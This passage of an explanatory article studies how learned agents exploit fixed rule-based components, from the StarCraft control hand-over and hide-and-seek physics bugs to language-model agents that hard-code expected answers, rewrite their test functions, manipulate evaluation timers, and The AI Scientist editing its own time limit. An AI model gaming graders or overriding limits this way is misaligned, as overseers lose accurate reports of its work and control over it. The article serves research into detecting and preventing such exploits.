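# How learned agents exploit the fixed rule-based systems they work with

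## What does it mean to exploit a rule-based component?

A learned agent is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than hand-written rules. Learned agents often work beside software that does follow hand-written rules, such as a game's computer-controlled opponent, the scheduler that allocates a data centre's machines, the procedure that matches buyers with sellers in a market, or the filter that blocks unsafe commands. This rule-based software always responds the same way in the same circumstances, so an agent that trains beside it for long enough can learn to steer it and to profit from it in ways the software's designers did not intend.

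A clear case comes from StarCraft II, a video game in which players build and command armies. *The StarCraft Multi-Agent Challenge* (Samvelyan, Rashid et al., 2019) turned small battles from the game into a benchmark for teams of learned agents. Each agent controls one unit and sees only what is near that unit. The game's built-in AI controls the opposing army using handcrafted rules of thumb. The learned agents win if they kill every enemy unit before time runs out.

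In *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026), a collection of 26 surprising episodes from AI research, Jakob Foerster, one of the benchmark's creators, describes the first training runs. Rewards were going up, and the team thought the agents were learning to fight. When the researchers looked at the behaviour, they found that the agents had learned to run out of the simulator's "field of control", the area within which they commanded their units. There, the simulator handed the units back to StarCraft's own AI, which Foerster calls "pretty competent", and that AI fought the battle for them, so scripts commanded both armies. The team fixed the benchmark by changing the boundary logic so that the built-in AI could no longer step in.

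Foerster's account is a recollection published seven years after the benchmark, and it gives no win rates, so it is hard to tell how much the trick helped. But it fits what the team wrote at the time. Idle StarCraft units normally return fire without orders, and Samvelyan and colleagues turned this off for the learning side to limit the game AI's influence. *QMIX* (2018), an earlier paper on the same kind of battle, did the same so that agents would not rely on "built-in StarCraft II utilities". The researchers knew that the game could do some of the agents' work for them, but they had missed one of the ways.

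### Agents, rewards and components

In this field, an agent is a program that observes its situation and chooses actions, and its policy is the rule it uses to choose them. In reinforcement learning, the agent learns its policy by trial and error. It acts and receives a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the policy so that actions that led to more reward become more likely. Training aims to increase the return, which is the total reward over time, usually with later rewards counting for less. In one setting of the StarCraft benchmark, a won battle earns +1 and a lost one −1. The default setting adds smaller rewards along the way for damage and kills, a practice called reward shaping, which Foerster's runs did not use.

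A language-model agent is another kind of learned agent. It is built around a large language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text and usually then with reinforcement learning. Other software lets the model act as well as write. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) lists typical actions: executing code, manipulating files, running tests and revising the results.

A rule-based component is a part of the agent's surroundings that follows hand-written rules and does not learn while the agent trains. An agent and a component are coupled when the actions of each affect what happens to the other. In the StarCraft runs, the agents' movements decided when the hand-over took place, and the scripted AI's orders then decided whether the agents collected their reward. Only the agent adapts, and its policy moves towards its best response, which is the policy with the highest return against that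 component.

### Three tests for an exploit

To exploit a component is to gain from its predictable behaviour in a way that defeats its purpose. The idea is older than learned agents. In the Belfer Center's *The Coming AI Hackers* (2021), the security technologist Bruce Schneier defined a hack as something a system allows but its designers neither intended nor anticipated. A hack follows the rules but subverts their intent, at the expense of some other part of the system. Schneier meant the definition to cover tax codes and sports as much as computers, and he conceded that it is subjective. Three tests make it somewhat less subjective.

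The component swap test replaces the component with another that does the same job and measures how the agent's return changes. If the gain vanishes, it came from the old component's particular behaviour. The replacement has to be about as capable as the original, since a stronger opponent lowers any agent's return. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of failures in language model evaluation, similarly recommends that a report of reward hacking state whether the behaviour persists once the loophole is closed.

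Behaviour meets the purpose test if it defeats what the component was for, and the cost test if it leaves someone else worse off. In 2021 Schneier described the loser as another part of the system, but his later book, as quoted in *A Hacker's Mind (Book Review)*, uses the phrase "someone else affected by the system", which suggests a person or an organisation.

Nobody has published a swap test on the StarCraft runs, but the result is easy to work out. The runs involved both a rule that handed over control at the boundary and a scripted AI that received it. If a different hand-over rule ended the battle when a unit crossed the line, the gain would disappear. Replacing the scripted AI with another that fought equally well would change little, because the agents would still have a capable stand-in. The agents therefore exploited the hand-over rule, and running away helped them because the scripted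 AI did its own job properly.

The agents fairly clearly defeated the purpose of the hand-over rule, which presumably existed so that units without a commander would not stand idle. They used it to avoid commanding at all. They also defeated the purpose of the benchmark, which was to measure learned control. Harm is harder to identify, because the enemy army is software and has nothing to lose. The researchers suffered a small harm, since they lost some training runs and would have drawn a false conclusion if they had trusted the reward curve.

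Kiting is an ordinary skilled move that makes enemy units give chase while staying far enough away to take little or no damage. One battle in the benchmark sets three Stalkers, which shoot from a distance, against five Zealots, which have to come close. Samvelyan and colleagues describe kiting as the only way for the Stalkers to win, and the agents must keep it up for at least 100 time steps. Since the designers built the battle around this tactic, using it cannot defeat their purpose, and nobody is harmed beyond losing a game. Yet kiting may well fail the swap test, because it works only if the Zealots keep chasing, as their script makes them do. Against an equally strong opponent that refused to chase, it would lose much of its benefit. Focus fire, the tactic of concentrating all shots on one enemy at a time, should survive the swap much better, because a dead unit stops fighting back no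 matter who commanded it.

The swap test is too broad on its own because it detects any dependence on a component's habits, and a good player who has studied one opponent also depends on that opponent's habits. The purpose test therefore has to decide, but it rests on the least tangible evidence, which is what the designer had in mind. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, illustrate the difficulty with two surprising solutions. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, won a game against the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that astonished experts. A simulated robot arm was supposed to stack a red block on a blue one, but it earned reward for the height of the red block's bottom face, so it turned the red block over instead. Although people admire the Go move and don't want the flipped block, Krakovna and colleagues place both on one spectrum and say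 that there is no objective way to tell such solutions apart.

People can also change their minds afterwards about what a rule is for. In *A Hacker's Mind*, Schneier recalls the Formula 1 team that arrived in 1975 with a six-wheeled car. The rules did not specify how many wheels a car could have. The governing body later required four, but other hacks, including many in banking, became accepted practice. People who dispute whether a language-model agent cheats when it uses a chess engine to win at chess are likewise disagreeing about what the rules were for.

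One way to avoid this difficulty is to decide in advance what counts as an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (Roth, Samanta and colleagues, 2026) planted bugs in text-based games and left the faulty source code where the agent could read it. A program could then record every use of a bug, without anyone having to judge the agent's intent. Across twelve language models, agents exploited the planted bug in an average of 34.8% of runs, each consisting of three consecutive games. The rate ranged from 8% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 50% for Qwen3.6-Plus, though each model had only about two dozen runs. These figures show that agents exploit flaws placed where they can find them, but are a poor guide to how often agents would find flaws that designers leave by accident.

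### Exploiting a component and exploiting a bad reward

Some failures look similar but come from the reward. In the boat-racing video game CoastRunners, players score by hitting targets along the course and get no points for progress around it. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent trained on the score, on the assumption that a high score would go with finishing the race. The agent found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to when they reappeared. Although its boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, the agent scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

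This is reward hacking, which means earning a high measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. The StarCraft agents were also reward hacking in this broad sense. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* limits the term to exploits aimed at the reward or the measuring mechanism, which probably excludes the hand-over. Under either definition, the underlying fault is different in the two games. If every component worked as its designers wished, a StarCraft agent that won all its battles would have done what the researchers wanted, but a CoastRunners agent might still get the highest possible score without ever crossing the finish line, because the score was the wrong thing to reward.

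Dharna and colleagues classify an exploit as a fault in the reward or in the environment according to which one is changed to fix it. They admit that the distinction is fuzzy, since the StarCraft hand-over would have counted as a reward problem had the team penalised the agents for it instead of changing the boundary logic. This seems a weakness in the scheme, because the agents' behaviour would have been the same either way, and the classification should not depend on which fix an engineer chooses. Asking whether the reward measured the right thing gives an answer before anything is fixed.

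Even so, the two faults very often occur together, because a badly chosen reward makes some odd event worth repeating and a predictable component lets the agent repeat it at will. In CoastRunners the reward was wrong, but the agent could collect so much of it only because the targets reappeared on a fixed timetable that it could learn. Otherwise the boat could have hit the lagoon's three targets only once and would have had to go elsewhere for more. The StarCraft benchmark is a second example. Its shaped reward counted damage to enemy units and their shields, and one race's shields grow back when the attack stops. Samvelyan told Dharna and colleagues that the agents learned to hold off, let the shields recover and attack again, when they could have killed the unit.

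Another, more mundane reason is that a rule-based component, such as a score counter or a set of software tests, often computes the reward.

### Components by the job they do

*EvalSafetyGap* warns against pooling different mechanisms of reward hacking into a single rate. Exploits of different components should not be pooled either, because what counts as defeating a component's purpose, and who is harmed by it, depends on the component's job.

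Opponents and controllers choose actions in the agent's world. A scripted opponent, a game-playing program that follows hand-written rules, is meant to challenge the agent, while a controller runs something on someone's behalf. StarCraft's built-in AI was the opponent on one side of the battle and became the controller on the other. The swap test is least reliable with opponents, for the reason the kiting example showed.

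Simulation engines compute what happens when the agent acts, such as how objects move and collide. An engine is supposed to imitate some world, and this purpose is rarely in doubt. An agent that benefits from an error in the imitation has learned nothing about that world. Krakovna and colleagues mention a simulated robot that was meant to walk but instead hooked its legs together and slid along the ground. They regard the bug as a symptom of the designer's mistaken assumptions. They argue that the same thing could happen outside simulation, for example to a traffic-routing agent whose designers assumed that the routing software had no security holes.

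Allocation and market rules determine who gets what. Examples include schedulers, network protocols, auction procedures and tax codes. Schneier describes a tax code as a series of algorithms that takes a year's financial information and returns the amount owed. Because people or programs share what these rules divide, one party's gain tends to be another's loss, and the cost test matters most.

Graders measure how well the agent has done. For language-model agents that write software, the grader is often a fixed set of tests. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes agents that write the expected answers into their code, copy a reference solution or exploit quirks in the sandbox, the closed-off environment in which the tests run. *EvalSafetyGap* adds cases in which models used cached answers or manipulated the evaluation's timer. When a grader's output is also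 the training reward, there is little difference between a flaw in the component and a flaw in the reward.

Safety filters check an agent's actions or outputs and block or change those they class as unsafe. Limits on time and computing power are similar. Dharna and colleagues report that The AI Scientist, a language-model system that runs machine-learning experiments, hit a two-hour limit on its code and tried to edit the limit to four hours instead of making the code faster. Unlike the other components, a filter exists only to stop the agent from doing something, so the agent gains by getting past it whenever the blocked action would raise the return.

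## Why does training find these exploits?

Reinforcement learning makes rewarded actions more likely, whether the reward came from skill or from a gap in the rules. It has no separate step that searches for exploits. The easiest way to see how this leads to an exploit is to work through a small component by hand.

### A scheduler that pays a job to leave early

A processor core runs one program at a time, so the operating system's scheduler decides which program, or job, runs next. Many systems, including Solaris, Windows NT and descendants of BSD Unix, use schedulers based on the multi-level feedback queue, a design explained in the textbook chapter *Scheduling* (Arpaci-Dusseau and Arpaci-Dusseau, 2023). A job's running time isn't known in advance, so the scheduler sets its priority by how it behaves. Each job starts at high priority with a fixed allotment of time. A job that uses up its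 allotment drops a level, while one that gives up the processor sooner keeps its level and gets a fresh allotment. This last rule is meant for interactive programs, such as a text editor that runs for a millisecond and then waits for the next keystroke.

The same rule lets a programmer cheat. A long calculation can pause for a trivial file operation just before its allotment runs out, and the scheduler then treats it as an interactive program. *Scheduling* warns that a job that runs for 99% of its allotment each time could nearly monopolise the processor. The textbook describes a user who rewrites a program by hand, but an agent that controls when the job pauses could find the same trick by trial and error.

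Suppose a scheduler divides time into 10 ms periods and has only two priority levels. The agent controls one job and earns a reward of 1 for each millisecond the job runs. At high priority, the job can either use its full 10 ms slice, after which the scheduler permanently moves it to low priority, or stop after 9 ms and keep its priority. A rival job, already at low priority, always has work to do. It gets whatever time the agent's job leaves free, and once both jobs are at low priority, each gets 5 ms per period.

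### Many players become one

The scheduler and the rival both affect what happens to the agent, but neither of them learns, and this simplifies the agent's problem a great deal. In general, write s for the current state, a for the agent's action and b for the actions of everyone else. The workings of the shared world, written T, give the probability of each next state s′ once all the actions are known. If the others follow a fixed policy π, which gives the probability of b in each state, the agent can average them out:

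T′(s′ | s, a) = Σ_b π(b | s) · T(s′ | s, a, b)

The rewards average in the same way. Since T′ no longer contains b, the game with several players becomes a decision problem with one, called a Markov decision process. The other parties are now part of the environment, like gravity in a physics simulator. *Adversarial Policies* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2019) uses this reduction to train attackers against simulated robots, and *L2E* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2021) uses it to train agents that adapt quickly to new opponents in poker and a simple soccer game.

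The state must include everything the others' choices depend on, and Wu and colleagues assume for brevity that the agent can see all of it. In the scheduler example, the state only needs to include the priority of the agent's job. The others can act at random as long as the odds stay fixed, because the formula averages over their actions. But they must not learn, because T′ would then change while the agent was still adapting to it.

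### The best response, and what it costs the component

The best response to everyone else's fixed behaviour is the solution to this one-player problem. If each period's reward counts for γ times as much as the one before, where γ is the discount factor, the agent's two courses of action return:

Using the full slice: 10 + 5γ + 5γ² + … = 10 + 5γ/(1 − γ)

Leaving at 9 ms: 9 + 9γ + 9γ² + … = 9/(1 − γ)

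With γ = 0.9, using the full slice returns 55 and leaving early returns 90. The returns are equal at γ = 0.2, and leaving early returns more at any larger value. Leaving early also defeats the purpose of the rule, because the job is not waiting for a keystroke, and it cuts the rival job's share from 5 ms to 1 ms per period.

The calculation does not include what the scheduler's designers intended. Researchers who study learning in games often say that a good algorithm must, at a minimum, be able to play optimally against a fixed opponent. An algorithm that failed to find the early exit would be defective by that standard.

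Exploitability measures how much a fixed policy gives away to its best response. For a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss, Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, start from this quantity:

exploitability of π = v* − v(π, b(π))

Here b(π) is the best response to π, v(π, b(π)) is what π earns against it, and v* is what an optimal policy earns against its own best response. The exploitability of a pair of policies is the average of their individual exploitabilities. In rock-paper-scissors, with 1 for a win and −1 for a loss, v* is 0, because nobody can beat a player who picks at random on average. A player who always picks rock earns −1 against paper, so this policy has an exploitability of 1.

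But the random player only breaks even against the player who always picks rock. Being hard to exploit does not make a policy good at exploiting others. In Leduc, a miniature version of poker, Timbers and colleagues found that a nearly unexploitable program won only 30% of what it could have won from a weak opponent. Training against one fixed party pushes an agent towards that party's weaknesses.

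### Changing the rule

*Scheduling* remedies this by adding up a job's processor use across slices, so that the job drops a level after 10 ms in total, however often it has paused. Under this rule, a job that leaves at 9 ms has 1 ms of its allotment left. In the next period it uses that 1 ms, drops to low priority and gets half of the remaining 9 ms, for a total of 5.5 ms. After that it gets 5 ms per period. With γ = 0.9, leaving early now returns 9 + 4.95 + 40.5 = 54.45, against 55 for using the full slice. Leaving early is worse at every discount factor, because the job gives up 1 ms in the first period and gains at most 0.5 ms in the second, after discounting.

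This is a component swap test done on paper. Replacing the old rule with the corrected one lowers the agent's best return from 90 to 55, so 35 of the original 90 came from one clause in the old rule. If the corrected rule counts as unexploitable, the old rule's exploitability is 35, although the term fits loosely because the scheduler has no return of its own.

The example omits that real schedulers have more levels, that pausing may slow the job's own work, and that an agent with finer control would leave at 9.9 ms instead of 9. The most important omission is the priority boost, a rule that moves every job back to the top at regular intervals so that none starves. With a boost every 100 ms, the interval in the textbook's illustration, the exploit would still work, but by a smaller margin. A job that left early would get about 80 ms out of every 100, and a job that used its full slices would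 get about 50.

### What makes discovery likelier

Training may never find a best response, even when one exists. With A possible actions at each of T steps, there are A^T sequences of actions, so two actions over 20 steps give about a million sequences. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023), in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon*, prove that when only one sequence earns a reward, any algorithm may have to try about half of all the sequences to have an even chance of finding that one.

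Many tasks are much easier than this. Laidlaw and colleagues mapped every state of 155 deterministic tasks, including 67 Atari games, and calculated the average return from taking each action and then acting at random. In 104 of the tasks, always picking the action with the highest average return was optimal. PPO, a standard learning algorithm, found an optimal policy within five million steps in 80 of these 104 tasks, but in only 15 of the other 51. A task's effective horizon is roughly how many steps ahead a learner must search exhaustively before the results of random play are enough to identify a good action.

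The scheduler exploit has a very short effective horizon. Suppose that whenever its job has high priority, the agent tosses a coin to decide whether to leave early. With γ = 0.9, having high priority is then worth about 58. If the agent makes one choice deliberately and then tosses coins afterwards, leaving early returns about 61 and using the full slice returns 55. So an agent that has learned nothing yet can already measure the advantage of leaving early.

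Quick feedback helps for this reason, but an agent can find exploits without it. Gleave and colleagues rewarded their attackers only at the end of each bout and gave them no access to the victim's internals. The victims were learned policies that the researchers had frozen, and the formula above applies to a frozen policy just as it does to a hand-written rule. In one game, a simulated humanoid tries to run past another. The attacker learned to fall down in contorted positions that confused the runner, and it won 86% of episodes without ever standing up, compared with 47% for a normal opponent. Its training took less than 3% as many time steps as the victim's.

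Determinism helps training find exploits because the agent can repeat a sequence of actions that worked. If outcomes vary, the agent needs a policy that copes with the variation, and more trials to tell a good action from a lucky one. Randomness probably slows learning more than it prevents it. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) presents evidence that a low effective horizon also helps explain why reinforcement learning succeeds where outcomes are random.

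It also matters whether the agent can see what the component responds to. *Efficient Algorithms for Learning to Play Repeated Games Against Computationally Bounded Adversaries* (Freund, Kearns and colleagues, 1995) analyses a game called contract, in which both players choose 0 or 1 in every round and the learner gets paid only if both choose 1. One family of fixed opponents chooses 1 only if the learner passed up a payment at certain earlier points, so a learner that takes every payment soon gets none. Besides predicting such an opponent, the learner has to give up some payments to get later ones, just as the agent's job gives up its last millisecond. Because the learner can see all past moves, Freund and colleagues can offer a fast algorithm that earns at least half of the optimum. A job that could not see its own priority would have to infer it, for instance from how much processor time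 it got.

An exploit is also more likely to turn up when a model makes more attempts at each problem. If it turns up by chance with probability p in each attempt, the probability that it turns up at least once in n attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For p = 1%, that is 15% with 16 attempts and 47% with 64. *SimHack* (Deng, Bie and Ponomareva, 2026) varied the number of attempts per problem from 16 to 64 as part of 325 training runs in which language models learned to solve programming problems. In most runs, the flaw was that a model could write its own version of the function that tested its code. More attempts per problem could make the exploit reach half of all attempts sooner.

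*Systematic Reward Hacking and Prime Sprints* (2026), from the AI company Prime Intellect, reports a direct test of rarity. The company's researchers asked a small language model for stories about an ancient forest and secretly rewarded it for using a particular word, which was different in each run.

| Secretly rewarded word | Stories containing it before training | Training steps until half of the stories contained it |
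|---|---|---|
| whisper | 83.59% | 0 |
| forgotten | 7.81% | 11 |
| midnight | 1.56% | 18 |
| ocean | 0.47% | 44 |
| copper | 0.31% | 45 |
| Tuesday | 0.16% | more than 100 |

Prime Intellect concludes that rare exploits emerge slowly but are never safe. The evidence for the rarest exploits is thin, because the three lowest percentages match just one, two and three stories out of 640. Still, "Tuesday" had reached 47.7% of stories by step 100. The company adds that its conclusion applies only if the model has some chance of producing the exploit to begin with, because otherwise training has nothing to reinforce.

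The rarity of an exploit before training only partly explains how long a model takes to learn it. Deng and colleagues found that a model that exploited the tests more often before training could take longer to do so routinely. The timing also depended on the order of the problems and the learning rate, and it varied by chance between identical runs. These findings are compatible with the forest experiment, because that experiment changed only the word, while Deng and colleagues compared different starting models.

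An exploit can also take over faster when reward is hard to earn by doing the task as intended. In further Prime Intellect runs with "silver" as the secret word, the word took over after 77 steps when the model could gradually get better at the stated task, but after only 38 when the task was so strict that the model hardly ever passed. Roth and colleagues saw a similar pattern without any training: their language models generally used planted flaws more often when the game was harder, for example when Wordle allowed fewer guesses. They also let three models play ten games of Wordle in a row, with a memory of earlier games and access to a file that contained the solution. The models often needed several games to find the file, but once they had used it, they almost always used it again.

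An agent also needs a high enough discount factor to learn an exploit that pays off only in later steps. With γ = 0, the agent in the scheduler example compares 10 ms with 9 ms and uses its full slice. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025) bases a training method on this. In one experiment, a language model wrote tests for a programming task and then wrote code to pass them. Ordinary reinforcement learning taught it to write tests that were trivially easy to pass. The researchers then trained each step only on its immediate reward, which could include an overseer's opinion of how useful the step would be later. The model did not learn to write trivial tests, and it wrote better code as judged by separate tests. The method does not prevent single-step exploits, and Farquhar and colleagues accept that it may also keep an agent from learning good plans that the overseer does not understand.

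### Why a learner can miss an exploit

A poker bot that always calls, meaning it only ever matches bets, is about as predictable as an opponent can be. A perfect best response would win 2.33 big blinds per game from it, summed over both seats (a big blind is the larger of the two forced bets). The learned agent that Timbers and colleagues trained against it won 1.61, or 69% of that. An older method won 2.31, but only because its designers had built in the assumption that the opponent always calls, which the learned agent had to approximate by trial and error.

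A learner also needs a first success to build on. The same team trained exploiters against successive versions of a chess program that had learned by playing itself. An exploiter beat the version with 50,000 rounds of training, but none succeeded against versions with 100,000 or more. Timbers and colleagues believe that the exploiter could not find a first win and so had nothing to learn from. The program could still be beaten, since stronger settings of the chess engine Stockfish beat it.

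Language models can miss planted exploits too. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes about 750 programming problems whose graders have 26 kinds of flaw. Mid-sized Qwen 3 models learned to use the flaws very slowly, if at all, unless the prompt told them to look. Some of the apparent exploits were genuine attempts at a solution, with bugs that weak tests failed to catch. EleutherAI suspects that these models tend not to carry the habit of exploiting flaws from one problem to the next. Yet Deng and colleagues saw exploits become dominant in smaller Qwen 3 models. In each of their set-ups, every problem had the same flaw, so each discovery reinforced the same exploit, whereas EleutherAI divided its training among many flaws. That may explain part of the difference in results, although EleutherAI also tried other mixtures of flaws without success.

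A learner can take extremely long to find a good policy even if it always knows which small change would help most. *Softmax Policy Gradient Methods Can Take Exponential Time to Converge* (Li, Wei and colleagues, 2021) proves this for a standard method that adjusts the probabilities of actions in whichever direction raises the return. For some problems, the number of updates is at least the number of states raised to a power that itself grows exponentially with 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor. A discount factor near 1 makes delayed exploits worth having, but it also greatly increases the worst-case time needed to learn them.

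Some components would defeat any efficient learner. Freund and colleagues point out that a fixed opponent can compute its moves from the history of play in a way that looks random to anyone with limited computing power. They also consider opponents with a finite number of internal states. If such an opponent moves between its states at random, even approximating the best response is PSPACE-complete, so computer scientists expect no fast general method for it. Few schedulers or game scripts are likely to be this hard to learn to beat. If only the opponent's actions are random, and a learner can visit all of its states reasonably soon, Freund and colleagues' fast algorithm plays almost optimally.

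The simplified scheduler does not meet the condition about visiting states, because a job that drops to low priority can never return to high priority and try something else unless training restarts the system. A real scheduler with a priority boost repeatedly moves the job back to the top, so the boost, which exists to keep jobs from starving, would also make the exploit easier to learn.

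## How have agents exploited game engines and scripted opponents?

In 1981 the American computer scientist Douglas Lenat won a national tournament of *Traveller: Trillion Credit Squadron*, a war game in which each player designs a fleet of spaceships on a budget of a trillion credits and fights the other fleets under a long published rulebook. Lenat had given the rules to Eurisko, a program he had written. Eurisko designed fleets, simulated battles between them, and revised both the designs and its own rules of thumb based on the results, while Lenat reviewed its ideas and discarded the bad ones. Most players brought a small number of large ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow and heavily armoured, with many small weapons. The organisers changed the rules for 1982, Eurisko searched the new rules, and Lenat won again. He stopped competing after the organisers threatened to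 end the tournament if he came back.

Eurisko is only a distant ancestor of today's learned agents. Lenat wrote its first rules of thumb by hand, and in his 1983 article on the program he credited himself with 60% of the win and Eurisko with 40%. But the game's rulebook was fixed, and Eurisko, which could play thousands of battles, found fleets that human players had overlooked. Those fleets beat the other contestants, and the organisers evidently thought they spoiled the game, so it is fair to call the fleets exploits even though they broke no rule.

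Later cases also involve overfitting, which means learning behaviour that works in the exact training setting but fails after a change that a competent player could easily handle. Overfitting often looks like exploitation because both can depend on predictable behaviour in a component. However, an exploit defeats the component's purpose even when the exploit works, whereas an overfitted policy may do what its designers wanted until something changes.

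### Hide-and-seek and the physics engine

In *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019), Baker, Kanitscheider and colleagues trained two teams of agents to play hide-and-seek in MuJoCo, a program that simulates the physics of solid objects. The hiders earn +1 on each time step when no seeker can see any of them, and −1 otherwise. The seekers earn the opposite. Agents can move, grab a nearby object, or lock an object in place, and only the team that locked an object can unlock it. The seekers must stand still for the first 40% of each game while the hiders prepare. Both teams learn, so the fixed rule-based system here is the physics engine.

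After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes. About 75 million games later, the seekers learned to move ramps up to the shelters and jump in. The hiders needed only another 10 million games to learn to drag the ramps to the edge of the play area and lock them there. The researchers thought this would be the last stage, but after 380 million games in total the seekers had learned to surf on boxes.

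To surf, a seeker brings a box to one of the locked ramps, which it cannot move but can still climb. It climbs the ramp onto the box, grabs the box, which binds the two together, and then moves as usual. The box slides along beneath the seeker to the shelter, where the seeker gets in over the wall. This works because the simulation's movement command applies a force directly to the agent's body, whether or not the agent is touching the ground. A person standing on a crate could not do this, because people move by pushing against whatever is under their feet.

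The hiders responded by locking all the boxes before they built their shelter, which partly defended them against a flaw in the engine without anyone repairing it. Their average reward still kept falling, and Baker and colleagues think this is because one or two hiders often didn't have time to lock every box.

Dharna and colleagues describe how the hiders also exploited a flaw, which let them remove ramps from the game. They pushed a ramp into a corner of the play area at just the right angle, and the physics engine let it pass through the wall. Physics engines commonly allow solid objects to overlap slightly and then push them apart, so the engine probably pushed the ramp out on the wrong side. Without ramps, the seekers could not climb over anything. OpenAI wrote in a post about the experiment that agents quite often exploit the environment or the physics engine.

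The hiders used an even simpler trick in early versions of the game, which had no outer boundary. They picked up a wall and ran backwards away from the seekers forever, holding it in front of them. The researchers enclosed the play area and added a penalty of −10 for agents that went too far outside it.

Box surfing and ramp removal both exploit the engine, since they work only where it fails to simulate a world accurately. Neither is overfitting to one opponent or map, because the opponents kept changing and the training program generated new rooms and walls and moved the objects around. A more faithful engine would prevent both exploits, but the agents could still build shelters and use ramps.

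Competition did not stop the agents from exploiting the environment, and it probably made the problem worse, because each time one team found a good defence, the other had a reason to search for a stranger strategy. Seven years ago, the paper reporting this experiment listed environments without such loopholes as a direction for future research. In 2026, Dharna and colleagues still describe environment design as finding and fixing one exploit after another.

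### When the game misjudges success

NetHack is a text-based adventure game from 1987 in which the player explores a dungeon full of monsters. In one benchmark task, the agent has to find the Oracle, a character several levels down. The only reward is 50 points for reaching her. No agent had made real progress on the task without copying human players.

In *Motif*, Klissarov and colleagues (2023) asked Llama 2, a language model, which of two messages from the game looked more like progress. They repeated this for many pairs and turned the answers into a second reward. An agent trained on both rewards completed the task in about 30% of games (Dharna and colleagues give the figure as 40%). But when the researchers watched the agent play, it almost never left the first level.

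The agent had learned to wait, sometimes for thousands of turns, for a monster called a yellow mold. It killed the mold and ate the corpse, which contains a hallucinogen. A hallucinating player sees monsters as other creatures chosen at random. The agent then found another monster and stayed near it without fighting back, even if the monster attacked. If the agent survived and the hallucination lasted long enough, the monster would eventually look like the Oracle. The benchmark's success check identified the neighbouring character by its appearance, so it recorded a win.

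The agent exploited the success check that researchers had later added to NetHack, not the game itself, where hallucination worked as the designers intended. This was not overfitting in the ordinary sense, because NetHack builds a new dungeon for every game. The agent could not memorise a route to a mold, and it needed some skill to survive until one turned up.

Klissarov and colleagues also tried a corrected check that accepted the Oracle only if the agent was not hallucinating. Their method still solved the task, though less often, so part of the original success rate came from the faulty check. This experiment resembles a component swap test, except that the agent trained with the new check and could adapt to it.

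Whether the exploit appeared depended on small changes in training. An agent that had only the 50-point reward never found it. When the researchers reworded the instructions to Llama 2, keeping almost the same meaning, the agent learned to go down the dungeon and look for the real Oracle. Several rounds of training may therefore fail to reveal a serious flaw in an environment, so a run without exploits is not reliable evidence that none exist.

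Dharna and colleagues describe a similar case in the building game Minecraft. A team at OpenAI first trained an agent to imitate videos of human players, then used reinforcement learning to teach it to make tools. If a player clicks an item in the game's recipe book and closes the inventory at the right moment, the item appears in the inventory, although the player never made it and cannot use it. The reward program checked only the inventory, so the agent collected rewards for these items.

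In the long run, this exploit reduced even the agent's own return. An agent with a phantom crafting table cannot make a pickaxe, and without a pickaxe it cannot reach the more valuable materials. Another version, given extra training on the opening minutes of human games, avoided the exploit. The researchers thought that it already knew how to make the basic tools and so could reach rewards that made the phantom items not worth pursuing. Greater competence kept this agent away from an exploit, whereas in NetHack it made one possible.

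The StarCraft agents let enemy shields regrow so that they could collect more reward for damage. In this case the flaw was in the reward rather than the check. Suppose an enemy unit has 100 points of health and 100 points of shield. Killing it at once yields 200 points of damage, while stopping three times to let the shield recover fully yields 500. The shield rule was meant to help a unit that escapes from a fight, but the agents exploited it along with the reward. There is no sign of overfitting. The team patched the flaw.

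### Playing from memory

The Atari 2600 has almost no randomness, so in most of its games, pressing the same buttons at the same moments from the start produces exactly the same result. This matters because the Arcade Learning Environment, a collection of these games that programs can play, became the most widely used benchmark in reinforcement learning.

In *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, Machado and colleagues (2017) tested a crude method called the Brute, which memorises sequences of actions that scored well and does not need to respond to what is on the screen. This works when the emulator is deterministic, because the same actions from the same starting point always produce the same result. In an earlier comparison, the Brute had beaten the best learning method of the time in 45 of 55 games.

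The remedy is to make the controls slightly unreliable. With sticky actions, the game sometimes repeats the agent's previous action instead of carrying out the new one. If the agent chooses action a at time t, the game executes

A_t = a with probability 1 − ς, or a_(t−1) with probability ς

where a_(t−1) is the previous action and ς is the stickiness, usually 0.25. A memorised sequence soon gets out of step with the game. If it contains 20 changes of action, for example, the chance that all 20 take effect on time is 0.75^20, or about 0.3%. A player who watches the screen can correct for the delay.

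Machado and colleagues compared the Brute with DQN, a neural network that chooses its actions from the recent images on the screen:

| Game | Brute, normal controls | Brute, sticky actions | DQN, normal controls | DQN, sticky actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asterix | 6,909 | 308 | 3,501 | 3,123 |
| Beam Rider | 1,132 | 428 | 4,687 | 4,552 |
| Seaquest | 621 | 81 | 1,397 | 1,431 |
| Space Invaders | 1,432 | 148 | 673 | 687 |

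The Brute lost 96% of its score in Asterix and 90% in Space Invaders, while DQN's scores barely changed. Researchers had previously tried starting each game at a random moment, but this works less well because the game remains deterministic after the first move, so methods like the Brute still score well.

The Brute clearly overfits. It undermined the benchmark as a measure of skill, but the games ran as usual and it did not defeat the purpose of any part of them. Determinism can also help an agent carry out a true exploit. Machado and colleagues mention that in Q\*bert, a game about hopping around a pyramid, an agent can trigger a bug with a perfectly timed sequence of actions. Sticky actions should make this harder too.

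The field has since largely accepted sticky actions as the remedy. *Dopamine* (2018), a software package for reinforcement learning experiments, turned them on by default after finding that they usually lower scores but don't change which of two methods does better. Later work found the remedy incomplete because sticky actions disturb only the agent's own controls. The game's computer-controlled characters still follow the same rules, and an agent that watches the screen can come to depend on those rules.

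### Beating one opponent and losing to others

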